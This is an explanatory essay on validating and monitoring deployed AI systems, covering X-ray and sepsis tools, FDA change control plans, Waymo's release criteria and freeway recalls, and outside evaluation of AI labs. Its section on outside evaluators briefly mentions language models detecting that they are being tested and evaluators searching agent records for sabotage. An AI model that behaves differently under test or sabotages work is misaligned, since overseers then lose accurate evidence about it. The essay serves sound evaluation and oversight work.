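Monitoring that relies on user complaints misses failures that users don't notice. People complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but someone who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. A fall in complaints can therefore mean that the system has improved or that its mistakes have become more convincing.

The X-ray tool has the same problem if radiologists start to trust it too much. Suppose it misses 15 collapsed lungs in a month, and the radiologists read unflagged images so quickly that they overlook 8 of the 15. The records show only the 7 misses the radiologists caught, so the alarm at 8 doesn't go off, and the tool looks better even though overreliance on it has made patients less safe.

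A second radiologist could reread a random sample of unflagged images, which would be unbiased but inefficient. With 8 hidden misses in a month of about 15,000 images, a sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain none. The team would find more by checking patients who had another chest scan or returned to hospital within a week. That search leaves out patients who went to a different hospital or died at home, so its count is a minimum.

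### Alerts that change the outcome

Even complete records can mislead if people act on a system's predictions. Suppose a model warns that 200 patients will develop sepsis. Without early treatment, 100 of them would, so half the alerts are right. Doctors treat all 200 patients early, which prevents half of the 100 cases. The records then show 50 cases among 200 alerts, and the model appears to be right only a quarter of the time.

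If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will learn that such patients have a 25% risk instead of 50%. It may then stop raising alerts about them, and more of them will develop sepsis. The distortion grows as treatment becomes more effective, and if early treatment had prevented all 100 cases, every alert would look like a false alarm.

Other predictions have the same problem. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high scores, and those appointments may keep the patients from coming back.

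*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how to monitor a model despite this effect. Looking only at patients who did not get the extra treatment can cause false alarms or delay real ones, even though the model hasn't changed those patients' outcomes. Doctors mostly leave patients with low scores untreated, so overall accuracy among untreated patients can change when doctors come to trust the model more, even if the model is as good as before.

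Their remedy is to compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients to whom the model gave a 20% risk, about 20% should fall ill. The comparison is valid if, among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have fallen ill without treatment. It can also work if doctors use information that the model lacks, as long as the resulting distortion stays constant, because it then cancels out when the team compares one month with another. It would no longer cancel out if, say, the doctors began to use a new blood test halfway through.

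Feng and colleagues combined this comparison with a form of CUSUM and applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When the calculator was left unchanged, the alarm sounded during the COVID-19 pandemic. When they continually retrained it, it adapted and stayed well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks still matched what happened. Retraining on data from real use therefore doesn't always go wrong, and their study doesn't show the harmful cycle in the sepsis example. They kept the retraining data separate from the monitoring data so that they could trust such a result.

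The method works poorly if doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, because few untreated patients are left to compare. A hospital could restore the comparison by withholding a random tenth of the alerts. Of 20 withheld alerts, about 10 would be right, so the measured rate would again be near 50%, though with a sample of 20 it could easily be off by 20 percentage points. But early treatment would have prevented sepsis in about five of those patients. A shadow run provides the same information before the hospital has promised anyone an alert, which is a good reason to make it long enough.

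Automatic retraining makes these problems more pressing. *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, from SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices, recommends that software flag unusual inputs and wrong predictions, send them for labelling, and start retraining once enough new examples accumulate or the inputs change enough. It also recommends repeating the full validation before an updated model goes live, and returning to the old version automatically if the new one does worse. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on the labels. If prevented cases of sepsis are labelled as false alerts in both the training and validation data, the retrained model will pass. The same thing happened when OpenAI judged its GPT-4o update by the kind of user rating it had trained the model on.

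### What old evidence is worth after an update

Suppose the developer of the X-ray tool releases version 2.2, and the hospitals have a year of good results from version 2.1. The usual first step is a regression test, which repeats old tests to check that the update hasn't broken anything. The team should compare individual images as well as totals. Version 2.2 might miss 4 of 1,000 collapsed lungs where version 2.1 missed 6, yet 3 of those 4 could be on images that version 2.1 got right. The tool would then have new weaknesses that the radiologists don't know about.

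Running both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, tested an update to Fibresolve. This software reads chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The developers had agreed in advance that the updated version could be at most 10 percentage points worse than the first.

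Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The old version detected 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and the new one 37 (44.6%), an improvement of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The update therefore passed, though the study doesn't show that it is better. If each version had read scans from a different group of the same size, the margin of error would have been about 15 points either way instead of about 5. Using the same patients reduces the margin because the versions disagreed on only about 10 of the 300, so most of the chance variation cancels out.

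Passing such a test means only that the new version is not much worse than the old one. Both versions missed more than half of the patients with the disease and detected only 11.8% of those whose lungs still worked well. If a developer compared each version only with the previous one, three updates could each lose 9 points and pass, for a total loss of 27. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compare the update with the version that the regulator originally authorised, which prevents losses from building up in this way if later updates are also compared with that version.

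An update can also be designed so that some of the old evidence still applies. Fibresolve still uses its first version when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. Results from the first version apply directly to those patients.

### Counting old miles towards a new version

For rare failures, repeating old tests is not enough, and developers would like to count the old version's record towards the new one. Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative Bayesian method to do this. In their earlier example, a company that was 90% confident of meeting its safety goal needed 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose it drives those miles and then updates the software. How many more miles it needs depends on how confident it is that the new version is no worse:

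| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles needed without a death | Time at Waymo's November pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | 3 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | 28 weeks |

A 1% doubt adds so many test miles because the method assigns the whole 1% to the worst case, in which the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just bad enough to exceed the limit. The old version's clean record is no evidence against that case, so only miles driven by the new version can make it less likely.

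In the 80% case, the company needs more miles for the new version than the 69 million it needed for the old one, even though it now has more evidence. This is because it began the first test 90% confident that the old version met a goal 100 times stricter than the human rate, but for the new version it claims only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If it has equally good independent evidence about the new version, it can start again from 90%. A very long clean record for the old version can even raise the number of new miles required, because it makes it more plausible that the old version was almost perfect, and therefore that the update made things worse.

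A company can use the same calculation when it moves unchanged software to another city, but it then has to put in its confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous. In both cases the result depends heavily on that confidence, so the company has to justify the number it uses. It might be justified in using 99.9% for a change to the colour of a warning light. For a retrained vision model, the developers could check how many of their past retrained models turned out worse than the ones they replaced. Even if none did, 20 replacements would be too few to support 99% confidence.

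### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and later changes that follow the plan don't need a new application. FDA staff said in a webinar that this applies to all kinds of device, not only those with AI.

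For AI devices, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. **A description of the modifications**, which lists the planned changes and the performance the device should have after each.
2. **A modification protocol**, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance.
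3. **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

One of its invented examples resembles the X-ray tool. Software reads chest X-rays and moves images to the front of the radiologist's queue if a feeding tube seems misplaced. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes and to work with new makes of X-ray machine. The manufacturer does both, meets the pass marks and releases the update without a new application. It then uses the same images to train the model to detect collapsed lungs too, which works equally well in tests. The manufacturer still has to apply again for this change, because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs.

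A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer tests it differently from the way the plan specifies. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard. That update also needs a new application. The rule is strict, but a manufacturer that could change the reference standard after seeing the results could make almost any update pass.

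The guidance also suggests questions about what happens after an update, such as how the manufacturer will track harmful events for each version, how it will notice changes in particular groups of patients, and when it will return to the previous version. An update is easier to undo if the manufacturer has answered the last question before anyone is under pressure to keep the new version running.

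The guidance is not binding. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends the same contents and covers the agency's three main routes to market. Few manufacturers have used the option so far. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. A research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also finds that most manufacturers don't use the plans, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

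Such plans suit a device whose changes the manufacturer can foresee. They work less well if a hospital's letter-writing software relies on a general language model that another company replaces several times a year. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency wants to draft guidance on such devices by the autumn of 2027. It also wants to finalise its broader guidance on AI devices, in draft since January 2025.

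### When users become test subjects

If monitoring works, there is a good argument for testing less and releasing sooner. Real use includes every situation at its true frequency, which no test set does. People also miss out on a useful system while it is being tested. If the X-ray tool would get 20 patients a month treated noticeably sooner, six more months of testing would deprive 120 patients of that benefit.

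The objection is that users become test subjects. Volunteers in a medical trial are told the risks, agree to take part and can leave. A patient whose hospital has just switched on new software usually has none of these protections, and a pedestrian in front of a driverless car can't opt out. The company learns by putting other people at risk. Telling users about the risks and giving them a choice answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help bystanders.

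How strong the objection is depends on how many people the system will harm before someone stops it:

harmed before the halt = failures needed for the alarm + failures per day × days of delay

For an X-ray tool that misses 5%, this is 8 + 0.5 × 14 = 15 patients. As long as radiologists still read every image with care, those patients wait about as long as they would have without the tool. It is then reasonable to rely on monitoring, because a failure mostly means losing the tool's benefit. If the hospitals used the tool to replace the radiologists, the same 15 patients might go home with an untreated collapsed lung, so the hospitals would have to establish the miss rate before doing so.

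Monitoring can take the place of advance tests when each failure does little harm, can be undone, and shows up quickly. A film service can try out a new recommendation model this way, since a few poor recommendations do its customers little harm. Monitoring can't replace advance tests when a failure could cause death or permanent injury, or harm that keeps spreading after the system is halted. A company can switch off an agent that has published private medical records, but it can't make people forget them. And if a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies or return to a more limited release.

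Harm that nobody reports is worth testing for before release, even when each case is fairly mild, because it may never be noticed afterward. If the hospitals' letter-writing model produces clumsy sentences, patients will complain and the hospitals can correct the style. But if a letter wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, the patient will probably stop without reporting it.

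## Deciding on release and checking someone else's validation

Before each stage of a release, someone has to turn many results into one decision. The X-ray team might have a miss rate, a false-flag rate, a record of how quickly flags appear, a list of untested cases and feedback from a radiologist who dislikes the tool.

One option is to set a pass mark for each result and release only a system that meets them all. With many pass marks, this often rejects good systems. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each of twelve independent pass marks has only a 28% chance of meeting all twelve. Another option is a weighted total score, but then points for fast flags could offset points lost for missed collapsed lungs. A reasonable compromise is to make a few pass marks absolute, such as the 1% limit on misses, and let a person weigh the rest.

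The team should also record when it set the pass marks, so that others can check that it set them before seeing any results. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that test results, thresholds and grading rules must be open to audit, because decisions to release a system or roll it back depend on them.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For the X-ray tool, the main claim might be that it gets patients with a collapsed lung treated sooner without making other patients less safe. Supporting claims could include:

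- **The tool misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs.** It missed 2 in a test on 773 patients.
- **Flags appear within five minutes.** The shadow run recorded the times.
- **Radiologists still read unflagged images carefully.** A second radiologist reread a random sample and found few mistakes.

Writing out the argument makes its assumptions easier to see. The first claim assumes that the 773 patients resemble those the hospitals see now. If too few of the 773 were lying down, the test result would still be correct but would not support the claim. Safety engineers call such a fact a defeater. The people who wrote the safety case usually want it to succeed, so someone else should look for defeaters.

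The safety case should also state the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after testing and safeguards, specifically enough for the hospitals to accept or reject it. For example, with 10 collapsed lungs a day and a miss rate of up to 1%, the tool could miss about 36 patients a year, who would then wait in the ordinary queue. "The remaining risk is low" is too vague. A named person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, here perhaps the medical director, should accept the risk or refuse the release.

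### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo, which employs the authors, decides whether a new version of its driverless car is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same analysis to new areas, new vehicle models and software updates that affect safety. Most of Waymo's twelve criteria mix measurement and judgement, so the last column is only a rough guide.

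| Criterion | What it asks | Rests mainly on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. System safety | Has the company analysed the hazards of the car and the service, and reduced those above its risk targets? | Judgement |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How hard would an attack be, and how much harm could it do? | Judgement |
| 3. Verification and validation | Does the system pass the checks attached to each written requirement? | Measurement |
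| 4. Collision avoidance testing | When other road users cause a conflict, how well does the car do compared with a reference driver? | Measurement |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | How does the predicted collision rate compare with that of human drivers, at each level of severity? | Measurement |
| 6. Impeded progress | How often does the car stop improperly, get stranded or slow down too much? | Measurement |
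| 7. Rules of the road | How well does the car obey traffic rules? | Measurement |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Does the car behave well enough near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists? | Judgement |
| 9. High severity | Have testers covered the foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how does the car do in them? | Both |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Has someone dealt with every known bug, assuming the worst plausible harm? | Judgement |
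| 11. Risk management | Has someone reviewed each risk that is still above "very low", and resolved it on time? | Judgement |
| 12. Field safety | Can the company spot new dangers on the road and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service? | Judgement |

The third criterion is mostly verification, despite its name, because it checks the system against written requirements. The reference driver in the fourth criterion is a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the danger. The measured criteria are partly forecasts. For example, the predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulations of how near-collisions could have ended.

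Three groups inside Waymo take part in the approval:

1. **Methodology owners**, one for each method, propose targets and write a report on the new version.
2. **A steering committee** of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. **The Safety Board** approves the targets beforehand and makes the final decision.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation. Favarò and colleagues don't give the numbers, but they cite other publications on how the company sets some of them. The Board uses judgement to combine the results. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release.

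The Board also decides how to release a version. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, allow more miles in one city than in another, and introduce the software gradually. These limits reduce the harm an unexpected fault can do, so the Board can sometimes approve a version it would not trust everywhere.

### Freeway closures as a test of the scheme

An obvious criticism is that Waymo judges its own evidence. The experts who write its safety case don't develop or run the tests, and another reviewer checks the safety case for bias, but that reviewer is also internal.

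Another criticism is that averages can hide harm to particular people. Suppose a car has 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers on most roads, but ten times as many as they do in construction zones, where it drives 0.1% of its miles. If human drivers crash equally often in both places, the overall reduction falls only from 95% to 94%, while road workers face ten times the danger they would from human drivers. Favarò and colleagues agree that averages aren't enough, and their criteria also cover individual events and particular groups of road users.

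Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones in 2026 tested this approach. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo's Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, where these events happened. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that seven cars drove into lanes under construction near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June.

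Waymo gave two possible causes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways later in the year.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found that cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).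 Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It had no final fix by the end of November, so its driverless cars were staying off freeways.

The twelfth criterion partly worked, since Waymo noticed the fault in April and restricted the service before anyone was hurt. The decision to return to the freeways worked less well. Perhaps the new software met a target that was too lax, or did worse on the road than Waymo had predicted, or the Board knowingly accepted the risk. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the targets and predictions. They also can't calculate a failure rate from the eleven incidents without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

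Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes. The figure is relevant to the cars' overall safety, but it can't show that they handle closed lanes, because it leaves out incidents without a serious crash.

Something similar may have happened with school buses. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected vehicles had already received new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining further school bus incidents in Austin in January 2026. When a company presents a fix, a reviewer should ask for tests of the situation that went wrong, as well as new totals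 for the whole fleet.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 9 requires developers to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. After sale, Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

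EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The X-ray tool would normally fall into the second group. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle rules.

The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer could choose a lax one in advance and pass easily. A reviewer still has to ask why the threshold is good enough. For most systems in the first group, developers may also assess their own compliance, so the criticism of Waymo's internal reviews applies here too.

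### Outside evaluators and what they can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a language model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone. And models may detect that they are being tested. Apollo therefore wants "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

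Anthropic promised evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

Google DeepMind has tried a more limited form of access. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in cryptographically secure environments. Such a setup is meant to test a private model on private questions without either side revealing its secrets. If the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the model on them. But such a test doesn't examine the company's procedures.

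More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of outside evaluations useful. Suppose an evaluator can open a million records of a company's AI agents at work, reads 300 at random and finds no sabotage. Up to 1% of the records, or 10,000, could still contain some, even if the evaluator recognises sabotage every time. The company could check whether the evaluator does recognise it by planting incidents, as the hospitals can with their grader.

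Evaluators also need to be free to report bad news. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and the access they had. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own evaluators, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on their findings.

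In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may soften their findings because they want to be invited back. A disclosure form can't remove that incentive. It would help if someone other than the company chose the evaluator, or if the contract guaranteed access for several years.

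Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, form internal safety teams and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

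Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline before an auditor has found anything. An auditor who starts in early January may also have no minimum standards to check the company against.

### Questions for any validation report

A buyer, regulator or journalist can learn a lot about a validation report by asking a few questions. The example answers below are for the X-ray tool, except the one about the hospitals' letters.

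| Question | Poor answer | Adequate answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do you claim, and for which uses? | "The tool is 99% accurate." | "It misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs in adults at these ten hospitals." |
| When did you set the pass mark? | "The results were well within acceptable limits." | "On 3 February, before the first test. Four misses in 773 would have failed the tool." |
| Where did the test cases come from? | "From a large and diverse dataset." | "They are the last 773 patients with a collapsed lung at the ten hospitals, with one image each." |
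| How certain is the result? | "We saw almost no failures." | "There were 2 misses in 773, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.8%." |
| Which group did worst? | "Performance was consistent across groups." | "Both misses were among the 232 patients lying down, where the rate could be as high as 2.7%." |
| Who judged the outputs? | "An AI model checked the letters." | "A grader that caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes. Two radiologists also read every letter it flagged." |
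| Does the system help in use? | "Radiologists like it." | "At the first hospital, the typical wait for treatment fell from 50 minutes to 30. It stayed the same at the hospitals still waiting for the tool." |
| What did you leave untested? | "Rare cases were out of scope." | "Patients who have had a lung removed. Their images go straight to a radiologist." |
| Did you test the version you are releasing? | "Yes, apart from some minor improvements." | "Yes, version 2.1. If the model changes, we will repeat the tests." |
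| What will make you stop? | "We will monitor performance closely." | "Eight misses in 30 days. The head of radiology gets the alarm and can switch the tool off." |
| Who could have refused the release? | "The leadership team was fully aligned." | "The medical director, who rejected version 1.9. The hospitals paid for the test, and the developer couldn't edit the report." |

An adequate answer can still be a reason to refuse approval. The tool meets the 1% limit overall, but the test can't rule out a miss rate of 2.7% in patients lying down. The hospitals could limit approval to patients who are standing or sitting. The test found no misses among those 541 patients, which puts the upper limit on their miss rate at about 0.6%. That limit is slightly too low because the hospitals would be choosing the group after seeing where the misses were, so they should confirm it on new images.
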